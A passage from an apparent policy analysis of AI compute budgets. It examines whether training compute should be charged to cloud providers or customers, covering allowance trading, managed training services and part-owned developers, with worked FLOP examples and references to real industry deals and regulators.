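Two smaller provisions are worth borrowing. If one of the companies is small enough to be exempt from reporting, the other is generally liable alone. If the customer has gone out of business and left no successor, the producer reports what it knows or can reasonably find out. Under a compute budget, the second would mean that a shell company couldn't dissolve before the end of the year to keep its training from being counted. P would be responsible for that training, and might ask a new customer's parent company for a guarantee before starting the run.

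### Trading allowances

Under the arrangements discussed so far, moving a charge from one company to another changes how much they may train. It may not if the regulator fixes the total and lets companies buy and sell allowances.

Suppose the regulator issues allowances for 16 × 10^26 FLOP and gives P and C half each. Together they want to use 19 × 10^26, so allowances are scarce and have a price, say $100 million for each 10^26. At that price, P cuts its own training from 7 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26, and C cuts its order from 8 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26. C still uses 4 × 10^26 on its own chips, so the total is 16 × 10^26.

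| Who must hold allowances for the order | Allowances needed (× 10^26) | Trade | Extra rent C pays P | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | P 6, C 10 | C buys 2 from P for $200 million | None | P gains $200 million, C pays $200 million |
| P | P 12, C 4 | P buys 4 from C for $400 million | $600 million | The same |
| Half each | P 9, C 7 | P buys 1 from C for $100 million | $300 million | The same |

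The provider adds the price of the allowances to the rent because it could sell them instead of using them. So the customer pays for them either way, and the amount of training doesn't change.

Economists have long made the same argument about taxes. Slemrod (2008), in *Does It Matter Who Writes the Check to the Government?*, describes the standard view that it doesn't matter which side of a market sends in the tax. A shop that must pay a $1 tax on each item charges more, while a customer who must pay the tax is willing to pay the shop less.

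A published cap-and-trade scheme for AI includes a small model that makes the point exact. A company chooses how many operations, x, to use. Its model's errors fall as 1/x^k, where k measures how quickly extra computing helps, and each operation costs a to run. The company wants errors and costs together to be as low as possible:

- It minimises x^(−k) + ax.
- At the minimum, one more operation reduces errors by exactly what it costs: k × x^(−k−1) = a.
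- Rearranging gives x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

If the company also needs an allowance costing b for each operation, the cost per operation becomes a + b, and the answer is x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

If k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company uses 10 units of computing without allowances. If it has to hold allowances and b is 0.03, the cost per unit rises to 0.04 and use falls to 5. If the provider holds the allowances instead and passes on their full cost, rent rises from 0.01 to 0.04 and use again falls to 5. Dividing the charge makes no difference either, because the two parts still add up to b. Only a double charge changes the result, raising the cost of rented computing to 0.07 and reducing use to about 3.8, while a company with its own chips still uses 5.

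The formula doesn't include the number of free allowances a company starts with. A company that receives allowances for 8 units uses 5 and sells 3, while one that receives allowances for 2 buys 3 more and also uses 5. Free allowances make a company richer but don't change how much it uses, because using an allowance means giving up the chance to sell it.

The economic model is part of a scheme that would cap the running of finished AI models but not training, partly out of concern for research. The algebra is the same whatever the operations are for, but its smooth curve fits training less well. Half of a training run may be worth very little, so a developer might respond to a higher price by cancelling a whole AI model instead of trimming the training of each one.

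### Permits weighted by risk

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph proposes tradable permits for training itself. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total computing available for them in a given period, and require developers to obtain permits. Independent evaluators would help set a multiplier for each developer, so that those with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same computing. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme.

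Developers hold the permits, so this looks like a customer rule, although Christoph doesn't discuss training under contract. That omission matters because the multiplier depends on who counts as the developer. Suppose C's safeguards are weak and its multiplier is 1.5, while P's are strong and its multiplier is 0.8. The 8 × 10^26 FLOP would require permits for 12 × 10^26 if C held them, but only 6.4 × 10^26 if P did. C would cut the permits required by almost half by having P appear as the developer.

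Attaching the multiplier to the model instead of the company would remove that saving, at least if the evaluators looked at both companies, since P protects the machines and perhaps the model's weights, while C decides how to release the model. Multipliers also loosen the cap, because if every developer qualified for 0.8, permits for 16 × 10^26 would cover 20 × 10^26 of actual training. The regulator would therefore have to issue fewer permits as safeguards improved.

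Christoph acknowledges that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold for a high-stakes run. Requiring allowances for all training, as in the running example, would avoid that but would bring many more small users into the scheme.

Governments could also require permits for building computing capacity, before any training takes place. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe a proposal from the *Plan A* scenario in which governments sell tradable permits of this kind, and expect it to be harder to evade than a tax on existing machines. Nobody would have to choose between charging the provider and charging the customer, because the builder would pay and pass the cost on to everyone who rents the capacity. But the permits would raise the cost of answering users' questions as much as the cost of training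 models, so they couldn't replace a limit on training.

### When it still matters who pays

Trading makes the charging rule unimportant only under fairly demanding conditions, the most obvious being that companies can trade. Suppose P and C keep their allowances of 8 × 10^26 each but can't trade them, and P gives priority to its own models. Under a customer rule, P trains with 7 × 10^26 and C with 8 × 10^26, for a total of 15 × 10^26. Under a provider rule, P has room for only 1 × 10^26 of C's work, so C gets 5 × 10^26 in all and the total falls to 12 × 10^26.

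Both companies must also be covered. In the model, if C is based in a country without allowances and the law charges only customers, C pays nothing extra and uses 10 units. If the law charges providers, C pays through the rent and uses 5. Evasion has much the same effect as a gap in coverage, and it is Slemrod's main reason for rejecting the idea that it doesn't matter who pays. Kopczuk and colleagues' diesel study is evidence that this happens in practice.

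Market power undermines the equivalence when a company can influence the allowance market. High rents from a dominant cloud company don't do so by themselves, since the company would take the allowance price into account whichever side paid it. Under the customer rule in the table above, C has to buy 2 × 10^26 of allowances from P, a rival that might prefer to leave them unused. If P has to hold the allowances instead, P needs to buy them from C. C still depends on P for machines, but P now depends on C for allowances. With only a handful of large developers, there may be nobody else to trade with.

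Rents also take time to adjust. If P had signed a three-year contract at a fixed price before the law took effect, a provider rule would leave P paying $600 million for C's allowances until the contract ended. Lenzen and colleagues make a related point about the Coase theorem, the economic result that bargaining can lead to the same use of resources whoever starts out with the rights. The theorem assumes that bargaining costs nothing, and even then, who starts with the rights affects who ends up richer.

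Trading may also defeat the purpose of the budget. Trading suits a government that wants to limit total training, but a rich developer could buy most of the 16 × 10^26 and pull further ahead of everyone else. The regulator could limit how much training any one company may do with the allowances it buys, but would then have to decide again whether C's training on P's machines counts towards P's limit or C's.

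## Managed training services

Many developers buy a managed training service, which falls between renting bare machines and ordering a finished model. The provider does part of the training work. The more the provider does, the harder it is to say whose training it is, so a charging rule needs tests that still work when both companies have contributed.

### Five kinds of service

A customer that rents bare machines, such as servers from Amazon's EC2 service, handles almost everything itself. Its engineers install the software, spread the work across the chips and restart the run when a chip fails. The customer also chooses the training method, controls the data and holds the model's weights.

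In a managed cluster, the provider maintains the machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one called HyperPod. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, the service monitors the cluster and automatically replaces faulty hardware, while customers have direct access to the machines and schedule their own jobs. Customers still choose the training method and data, and normally hold the weights.

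Tinker, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, is a fine-tuning interface, so its customers never deal with the machines. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Documentation*, a customer writes a short program on an ordinary computer, using its own data and loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors). Tinker then performs "the exact computation you specified" on a large group of chips, and the customer can download the weights. The provider still limits the choice of method. In the version documented in November 2025, customers could adjust only a small number of parameters, not the whole model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) also allow it to review what customers upload to check that they follow its rules.

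With Nova Forge, AWS sells access to unfinished models. The customer picks a checkpoint, a saved copy of one of Amazon's Nova models from early, middle or late in its training. The customer then continues the training on a mixture of its own data and Amazon's, as AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* explains. The customer decides what to teach the model, but can use "recipes", configuration files that specify how AWS's system runs the job. The customer's data stays in its own AWS account, according to AWS, though AWS may store the resulting weights elsewhere.

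Finally, the provider's engineers may help to build the whole model. Mistral, a French AI developer, offers everything from fine-tuning to full pre-training and has more than 100 custom models in production, according to its *Custom model training*. One client is HTX, a Singapore government agency that develops technology for the police and other security services. Mistral writes that HTX is building its own series of models, called Phoenix, "with the help of Mistral AI", but this doesn't make clear whose engineers made the main decisions. Mistral's engineers also help clients find relevant data, so they presumably see some of it. The contract determines who holds the weights.

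### Four tests

Four questions help decide whether a training run belongs to the cloud provider, the customer or both. They draw on the tax and chemical-reporting rules described earlier, but no known law applies all four to AI training.

- Direction: who decides what to train and how much compute to use, and who can stop the run?
- Weights: who owns the weights, or may use them?
- Failure: who bears the cost if the model turns out badly?
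- Know-how: whose methods and experience made the training work?

The table applies them to the five services. Some answers, especially those about failure, are inferences from the companies' documents, because individual contracts can change the standard terms.

| Service | Direction | Weights | Failure | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare machines | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
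| Managed cluster (HyperPod) | Customer | Customer | Customer, except for broken hardware | Mostly the customer |
| Fine-tuning interface (Tinker) | Customer | Customer, who can download fine-tuned versions of open models | Customer | Both |
| Continued training (Nova Forge) | Customer, with AWS's recipes | Customer, though AWS may store them | Customer | Mostly AWS |
| Custom model (Mistral) | Both, with the final decision left to the customer | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Mostly Mistral |

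The know-how test gives a different answer from the other tests in the middle of the table, and it is the worst way to decide who should be charged. AWS contributes its experience to every Nova Forge job, but it runs those jobs only because customers order them. Charging the supplier of know-how would also give AWS a reason to withhold its best training recipes, and customers would then waste operations rediscovering what AWS already knew.

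The failure test is easier to apply but also easier to manipulate. Tinker's standard terms are clear, since fees are non-refundable and Thinking Machines accepts no responsibility for the models that customers fine-tune. But the companies can change the result by adding a refund clause, as they can under the risk test for the US research tax credit. A refund may be useful evidence when a contract is otherwise unclear, but it shouldn't by itself change who is charged.

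Who directs the training is the best guide to who should be charged, because the case for charging customers depends on their directing it. But a customer can approve decisions it doesn't understand. The American Bazaar reports that Timothée Lacroix, a co-founder of Mistral, said the company advises clients on models and infrastructure but leaves the final decisions to them. A bank with no AI specialists, for example, might accept every suggestion Mistral makes.

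The run does not necessarily count as Mistral's, because the bank could leave the technical choices to Mistral and still decide what the model is for, how much compute it may use and whether to continue. A training contract could record those decisions by setting a maximum number of FLOP and naming the people who can stop the run. If the provider can exceed the maximum without asking, or the customer has no practical way to stop the training, the provider is probably directing it.

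Know-how and machines can also come from different companies. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* describes a service for customers that train on their own chips. They pay Mistral a licence fee for the platform but nothing for compute, and can pay extra for "forward-deployed scientists", Mistral researchers who work alongside the customer's team. A customer rule and a provider rule would both count this training against the customer's compute budget, because the customer ordered it and runs the machines, even if Mistral's staff did most of the skilled work.

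### When the provider keeps the weights

On its product page, AWS tells Nova Forge customers that "every model you build stays yours". But AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker HyperPod* explains that the checkpoints go into storage the service manages, and that AWS encrypts them with its own keys, not the customer's. These statements are compatible, because a customer can own a model without having the file. Who is charged under a compute budget should depend on whether AWS may use the model for anything except serving that customer. If it may not, the training should count against the customer's budget, wherever the weights are stored.

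A customer may have no right to take the weights away. OpenAI's *Custom models* described an earlier programme in which OpenAI's researchers changed every step of training to suit a client, who then had exclusive access to the resulting version of GPT-4. Customers of OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning service also depend on the provider. According to a notice quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, fine-tuned models keep running only until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI is winding the service down, and customers can start new jobs only until 6 January 2027. The customer's control is weak, but there is little reason to charge anyone else as long as nobody else can use the fine-tuned model.

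The answer changes if the provider can also use the model. Suppose P trains a custom model for C with 8 × 10^26 FLOP, and C has exclusive access for six months, after which P may sell the model to anyone. P would then have a model that took nearly a full yearly budget to train, but all of the training would count against C's budget. The clause suggested earlier for friendly clients, which covers any right for P to use the model, should therefore include rights that begin later. It should also cover the right to train P's next model on the custom model's outputs, since this could give P much of the benefit without access to the weights.

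Standard terms don't always make clear who owns a customised model. Under Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms*, Mistral remains the sole owner of its products and of modifications to them, except for "Customer Owned Developments", which include customisations that the customer makes. If Mistral's scientists make the customisations, ownership may depend on a separate contract. A regulator could ask P and C to state in the training contract which of them may run the finished model, copy it, train it further or learn from its outputs. If the contract omitted one of these rights, the regulator could presume that P had kept it.

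### When the provider learns from the work

Providers can also gain from a customer's training without any right to the model. Thinking Machines promises not to use customers' data to develop its own technology. But it owns the technical and usage information it collects while the service runs, and it may use that information to develop new products. Mistral AI's terms for products that run on customers' machines similarly let it use anonymised usage data, including performance measurements, to create new products.

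Lessons from other people's training could be very valuable to a provider. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, estimate that as much as 90% of the true cost of developing a model comes before the final run. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposes compute thresholds for start-ups, and their figure includes work such as collecting data, so it doesn't measure experimental compute. Still, it suggests why a provider might want its experiments charged to someone else's compute budget.

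In the running example, suppose P's engineers use 2 × 10^26 of the 8 × 10^26 FLOP in C's order to compare training methods, then use the best one for C's model and later for P's own. Charging those 2 × 10^26 FLOP to both companies would count the same operations twice. Such a rule would also be hard to limit, since engineers carry what they learn from one job to the next, and C's staff learn from P too.

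One could instead charge P only for experiments that C didn't need. If C ordered a small model for processing insurance claims, tests of a much larger design don't seem to belong in the order. But moving those 2 × 10^26 to P's account would bring P to 9 × 10^26 and C to 10 × 10^26, making the whole order lawful. Both companies might therefore be happy to agree after the training that some of the experiments had really been P's, so the contract they register before the run should state P's share.

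Ordinary clauses on usage data shouldn't be enough to charge the provider for training. They are so common in software contracts that a strict reading would charge the provider for almost all managed training. Access to the detailed results of particular experiments is better evidence for charging the provider, especially if P proposed the experiments and gave C a large discount. The discount may be P's payment for what it learns from them.

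### One base model for ten clients

Managed services often adapt one base model for many customers. This raises a question Appenzeller and Perault ask: if one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that another spent $40 million to pre-train, how much did the first one spend on it? A yearly budget doesn't require a figure for each model, so it can charge each company for the training it did.

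Suppose P trains a base model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP, ten clients each add 0.1 × 10^26, and nobody trains anything else that year. The machines performed 10 × 10^26 FLOP in total.

| Who bears the charge for the base | P (× 10^26 FLOP) | Each client (× 10^26 FLOP) | All accounts (× 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, once | 9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Every client, in full | 0 | 9.1 | 91 |
| The ten clients, in equal parts | 0 | 1.0 | 10 |
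| Nobody, because P made it "for clients" | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

Charging P once gives the right total and is easy to check. It also matches how Tinker's terms divide ownership, since Thinking Machines keeps any base model of its own but claims none of the changes a customer makes to it.

The main way around this rule is a relay, in which companies train the same model in turn. For example, P trains a base model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP and sells an unfinished checkpoint to C. C trains it with another 9 × 10^26 FLOP and sells it to a third company, which also trains it with 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The final model has used 27 × 10^26 FLOP, almost three yearly budgets, though no company has exceeded its own. Unfinished checkpoints are already sold commercially, for example through Nova Forge. A limit on each model's cumulative compute would prevent relays from avoiding the rule. Without such a limit, the regulator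 could apply a single budget to stages that the companies had planned together. The best evidence of joint planning would be a promise, made before the checkpoint's training began, to buy or sell it.

Current Nova Forge customers are far below this scale. For further pre-training of Nova Lite, one of the smaller models, AWS lists 16 machines with eight H100 chips each. At 40% of top speed, they would perform about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP in 30 days and would need more than six years to reach the 10^25 that each client adds in the example. For services like this, who is charged for the base model's compute matters far more than who is charged for the clients' additions.

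Charging every client in full would record 91 × 10^26 FLOP when only 10 × 10^26 took place. A client that adapted two such bases would be charged 18.2 × 10^26 and break the law, after doing only 0.2 × 10^26 of training itself. Clients also may not know what charge to expect. Casper and colleagues note that developers often can't tell how much compute an outside provider has used, and would let them estimate it from context and market prices. An estimate could be good enough for a report on one model, but a client needs an exact figure if a mistake could put it over its budget.

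Full charging is also easy to avoid. One client could take the base, make all ten adaptations and supply the finished models to the other nine. Its total would be exactly 10 × 10^26, and nothing would be charged to the others' budgets. P could also release the base for free. If the law exempted free resources, as Casper and colleagues propose for a model's total, the 9 × 10^26 would not count against anyone's budget. Providers have good commercial reasons to release a base. Amazon (2026) published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December so that customers could run it on their own machines or adapt it. These workarounds are another reason to charge P when it trains the base, whatever it does with the model later.

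Dividing the charge among clients gives the right total, but each client's share depends on how many clients there are. If ten more join, each share of the base falls from 0.9 × 10^26 to 0.45 × 10^26, and the regulator has to decide whether to refund the first ten, possibly for a year that has already closed. If five of the original ten leave, the remaining shares double to 1.8 × 10^26. P could also recruit friendly clients with unused budgets to absorb part of the charge. Because the base never counts against P's own budget, P can keep training new bases as long as it finds enough such clients.

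Charging nobody is much worse, because P could train five base models of this size, 45 × 10^26 FLOP in all, without using any of its budget if it could name a client for each. Almost every large developer sells access to its models, so almost any training could qualify as "for clients".

It therefore makes sense to charge P for the base by default and each client for what it adds. An exception seems reasonable if the ten clients ordered the base together, agreed on its design and their shares before training began, and left P with no right to use it. They would then be joint customers, each charged 1.0 × 10^26. The exception shouldn't apply if P can sell the base to an eleventh client or use it in its own products, even if the first ten paid in advance. Otherwise P could keep its own budget free by selling early subscriptions to companies with spare budgets.

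### Records that would settle the question

Managed services produce better records than plain rental does. Tinker, for instance, has separate commands for calculating changes to a model, applying them and generating text, so its logs can show when a customer was training. The purpose of generated text can still be unclear, because some training methods require the model to generate answers and then learn from their scores, and the customer could claim that those answers were for ordinary use. The order of the commands would help to check this claim, since answers that feed straight into an update are part of the training.

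For a shared base, the most useful documents are the dated contracts and the log of the base run. If the run began before any client had signed, the base was P's. AWS's recipes and the versioned checkpoints that Mistral advertised could show what each later job did and where it started. P could also give each checkpoint a fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the weights and changes if anyone alters them. When ten client jobs start from the same fingerprint, the regulator knows that they share one base and can charge for it once.

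None of these records would show by itself who made the decisions. For example, P could have devised a recipe that carries the client's name. The regulator would also need the project proposals, the messages approving each large run and the terms on who may use the base.

Apple's agreement with Google shows how much can depend on such details. In January, Google (2026) and Apple announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. In June, Apple presented five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". All five started from "a common initial foundation", and Apple scaled up their pre-training on cloud TPUs, AI chips that Google designs. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* adds that the models were distilled from Gemini models, so they drew at least partly on models Google already had.

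If the common foundation was an existing Google model, its training should count against Google's budget, and Apple should be charged only for later training. If Google's engineers trained it to Apple's order and Google can't use it, the training should count against Apple's budget, once and not five times. The type of contract doesn't settle which of these is right. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a Financial Times report that the deal is a cloud-computing contract and not a licence, but such a contract could cover custom training, finished models or both. A regulator would need to know when the foundation's training began, who approved it and whether Google may use the result. Neither company's announcement includes that information.

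## Compute-for-equity deals and part-owned developers

Cloud companies often own part of the developers they supply. Suppose provider P owns 30% of customer C, C uses 8 × 10^26 FLOP on P's machines to train its models, and the law charges training to the customer that orders it. C is charged for the 8 × 10^26 FLOP, because P's shares don't change who placed the order. But P gains when C's models do well and may have a right to use them. If the law ignores the stake, P can benefit from C's budget as well as its own. Otherwise, the regulator has to decide how much of C's training to charge to P.

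### How the deals work

In a compute-for-equity deal, a provider buys shares in a developer, and the developer spends much of the money on the provider's machines. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), calls this "circular spending". FTC staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using company documents dated up to September 2024.

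Suppose P pays C $1 billion for new shares, and C agrees to spend $800 million of that on P's cloud. If serving C costs P $500 million, P's net cost for the shares is $700 million. P could also pay partly in credits, which C could spend only on P's machines. One cloud company noted internally that its risk was limited because it could rent the machines to others or use them itself if the developer ran out of money.

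A spending commitment can also cover storage and running finished models, so its size is a poor measure of how much training will happen. FTC staff also found that some partners received much larger discounts than the cloud companies advertised, but couldn't compare these with the discounts other large customers had negotiated.

The deals often tie the developer to its investor in other ways. OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use. Several partnerships gave the cloud company a share of the developer's revenue. At least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions, and one effectively prevented the developer from releasing a new model before it was available on the cloud company's platform.

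The investor's rights over the developer's models are the most important terms for a compute budget. FTC staff found that more than one partnership gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code, in some cases with a right to test or sell it. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Executives at one company agreed that it made little sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when the company had already invested in a developer. Such an investor could use less of its own training budget by relying on models trained under the developer's.

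### The main deals in December 2026

At the time of the FTC study, Microsoft had invested about $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. By Anthropic's stock market listing in November, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

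| Investor | Developer | Stake or investment | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025 | $250 billion of further purchases from Microsoft's cloud |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6%, without votes | At least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4%, without votes | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion, agreed in November 2025 | At least $44.9 billion by 2033 |
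| Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $10 billion, agreed in November 2025 | Chips, through other companies' clouds |
| SpaceX | Cursor | A right to buy the company for $60 billion, agreed in April 2026 | Shared computing and joint work on models |

Microsoft announced its 27% stake when OpenAI restructured, and later share sales may have diluted it. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reports the $250 billion commitment and a less exclusive relationship, but OpenAI still accounted for about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. Microsoft also gives OpenAI time to pay. OpenAI owed it $6 billion at the end of June, as Prior (2026) reports from Microsoft's annual filing in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*.

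Anthropic must pay Amazon and Google the minimum amounts even if it doesn't use the machines. The figures for Microsoft and Nvidia come from *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

Chipmakers also invest in AI developers. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Broadcom also leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Broadcom is therefore Anthropic's shareholder, lender and equipment supplier. AMD's 2025 deal with OpenAI instead lets the developer acquire up to about 10% of AMD as it deploys AMD's chips.

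Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) reported that SpaceX could either buy all of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, later in the year or pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work. That work included shared access to computing, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*. SpaceX also trained its own models, because it had recently merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

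### Three ways to treat a part-owner

A law could give P and C separate budgets, combine them under one budget once P's stake in C reaches a threshold, or charge P for a share of C's training equal to P's stake. The table shows the results when P owns 30% of C and the law otherwise charges the customer. The result for a combined budget applies only if the threshold is 30% or less.

| Treatment | P (× 10^26 FLOP) | C (× 10^26 FLOP) | Over the limit |
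|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets | 7 | 12 | C, by 2 |
| Full combination | 19, shared with C | 19, shared with P | The group, by 9 |
| Proportional charging | 10.6 | 8.4 | P, by 0.6 |

Separate budgets are the simplest to run, and they keep C responsible for all the training it orders. But P could finance several developers, each with its own budget, and collect rights to all their models.

Under full combination, a part-owner and the developer share one compute budget, as affiliates do. That makes sense when the part-owner controls the developer, but less so when it has only money at stake and can't tell the developer what to train.

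Under proportional charging, C passes 30% of its 12 × 10^26 FLOP, or 3.6 × 10^26, to P. The charges still add up to 19 × 10^26, but C is now within its limit even though it hasn't reduced its training. Write s for the fraction of C that P owns:

- P's charge = 7 + 12s
- C's charge = 12(1 − s)

P is within its limit of 10 × 10^26 FLOP if it owns at most 25% of C, and C is within its limit if P owns at least about 16.7%. So if P sold 5% of C to a pension fund, P would be charged 10 × 10^26 FLOP and C 9 × 10^26 FLOP, because the pension fund has no training budget and its share of the charge stays with C. Both would then be within their limits, so a share sale could make 19 × 10^26 FLOP of training lawful without any change to the training itself.

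The effect is similar to splitting the charge for a contract, except that a stake also covers training on C's own chips. If companies with budgets own a fraction s of a developer whose yearly budget is B, the developer can train with up to B/(1 − s), as long as its investors have enough room in their own budgets. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic. In the example, a developer with those owners could train with about 13.9 × 10^26 FLOP on a budget of 10 × 10^26.

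Proportional charging is also hard on an investor without votes. If C decided to train more, P could go over its limit, and it could prevent that only by selling shares. The regulator would also have to record stakes by date, or P could sell shares just before the count and buy them back later.

### Company shares in emissions accounts

Companies face the same choice when they report greenhouse gas emissions from a business they partly own. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's corporate standard, which many of them use, offers three approaches. Under the equity-share approach, a company counts emissions in proportion to its share of the business. Under the financial-control approach, it counts all the emissions if it can direct the business's financial and operating policies for its own economic gain, and none otherwise. Under the operational-control approach, it counts all the emissions if it has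 full authority to introduce and carry out the business's operating policies.

Applied to training, the equity-share approach assigns 10.6 × 10^26 FLOP to P and 8.4 × 10^26 to C. Both control approaches assign 7 × 10^26 to P and 12 × 10^26 to C, assuming that P's 30% stake doesn't let it direct C's business. If P owned 60% and could direct C's finances, but C's founders fully controlled operations, the financial control approach would assign all 19 × 10^26 to P, while the operational control approach would still assign 12 × 10^26 to C. Financial control is probably the better test for a budget, because an owner that can replace the founders can eventually decide what C trains.

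The emissions standard lets each company choose its approach, which a compute budget couldn't allow. If P chose financial control and C chose equity share, P would report 7 × 10^26 FLOP and C 8.4 × 10^26, leaving 3.6 × 10^26 unreported. If they chose the other way round, they would report a combined 22.6 × 10^26. The standard warns companies about this problem in joint operations.

Equity share doesn't entirely avoid thresholds either. The standard lets companies leave out passive investments where they have no significant influence, and accountants usually presume such influence only when the investor holds at least 20% of the votes. If a compute budget copied this exception, an investor could escape the charge by holding non-voting shares.

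### Stakes kept below a threshold

US export law already has an ownership threshold. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on certain listed companies to businesses they own at least 50% of. The bureau suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027.

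A 50% threshold for combining budgets would be easy to state and fairly easy to check, but crossing it would halve the total budget available to P and C. They would have two budgets totaling 20 × 10^26 FLOP with P's stake at 49.9%, but only one budget of 10 × 10^26 at 50%. P would have good reason to keep its stake just below 50% and get whatever else it wanted through loans and contracts. Proportional charging avoids this sudden drop, because raising the stake from 49.9% to 50% would move only 0.012 × 10^26 FLOP of C's training to P.

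Anthropic's contracts show how easily companies can keep a stake below a chosen level. Google's share purchase included a clause that would reduce the number of shares and put the rest of the money into a note if the full purchase took Google over an ownership threshold, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon also holds notes that it can convert into shares only while its stake is at or below 12%. Lichtenberg reports that converting them all would bring its stake to 23.6%. These contracts don't show that the companies were avoiding regulation, but the same terms would keep a stake below an ownership threshold under a compute budget.

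Notes like these would also reduce a proportional charge. If an investor held 14.6% of C, it would be charged for about 1.8 × 10^26 of C's 12 × 10^26 FLOP. At 23.6%, it would be charged for about 2.8 × 10^26. A regulator could count convertible notes as shares even before the holder may convert them, but the investor would then be charged for a stake it might never own.

The regulator must also decide whether to count votes or economic shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the co-founders' company 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no economic rights. A voting test would combine Anthropic with that company and ignore Amazon and Google, whose shares carry economic rights but normally no votes. An economic test would count both investors and ignore the special share. The co-founders don't have complete control even with their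 majority of votes, because a separate trust can choose most of the board.

Voting power is the better basis for combining companies' compute budgets, because the purpose is to find companies that can coordinate their training. California's and New York's AI laws similarly define affiliates by control, without setting a percentage. Under those definitions, an investor with no votes and no other power over the developer probably wouldn't be an affiliate.

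### Influence without ownership

A test based only on shares would miss the influence a supplier can have over a developer without owning any of it. The developer might depend on the supplier for machines, owe it money, or need to meet its targets before receiving the next payment. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looks at the whole relationship between the investor and the other company. For some purposes, UK merger law requires only "material influence", which the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* on Amazon and Anthropic calls the lowest level of control that can bring a deal within its powers. The CMA considers whether the investor can affect how the other company is managed, including its strategy and commercial aims. Consultation rights and exclusive supply could therefore count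 even if the investor had few votes.

The CMA examined three of these partnerships and didn't open a full investigation into any of them. Its reasons differed:

- Microsoft and OpenAI: In March 2025, the authority decided that the partnership did not qualify for review, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). A CMA official explained that Microsoft had not moved from material influence to "de facto control", as ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reports.
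- Amazon and Anthropic: The authority reached no conclusion on influence, because the deal failed separate tests of turnover and market share, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*.
- Google and Anthropic: The authority found in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence. It published the full decision on the page for the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) that December.

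Under the Microsoft decision's findings, Microsoft and OpenAI would have shared one compute budget in March 2025 if the law combined companies at material influence, but would have had separate budgets if it required de facto control. The findings about Anthropic are out of date as a guide to influence, because its investors have since put in far more money and signed much larger computing contracts.

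A case-by-case test is also slow. *Open and shut*, an article by the law firm Macfarlanes, notes that the Microsoft inquiry took 15 months and that important parts of the partnership changed during that time. To avoid such delays, the law could list a few contract rights that trigger combination automatically, such as a right to approve C's training plan or choose its chief executive. P would try to write contracts that avoid the listed rights, but it would have to give up real powers to do so.

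Options to buy a company need their own rule. Suppose P owns no part of developer E but has an option to buy it. During the year, E trains with 8 × 10^26 FLOP and P with 7 × 10^26, and P buys E in December. P now owns the results of 15 × 10^26 FLOP, although neither company exceeded its budget. P could repeat this every year with a different developer.

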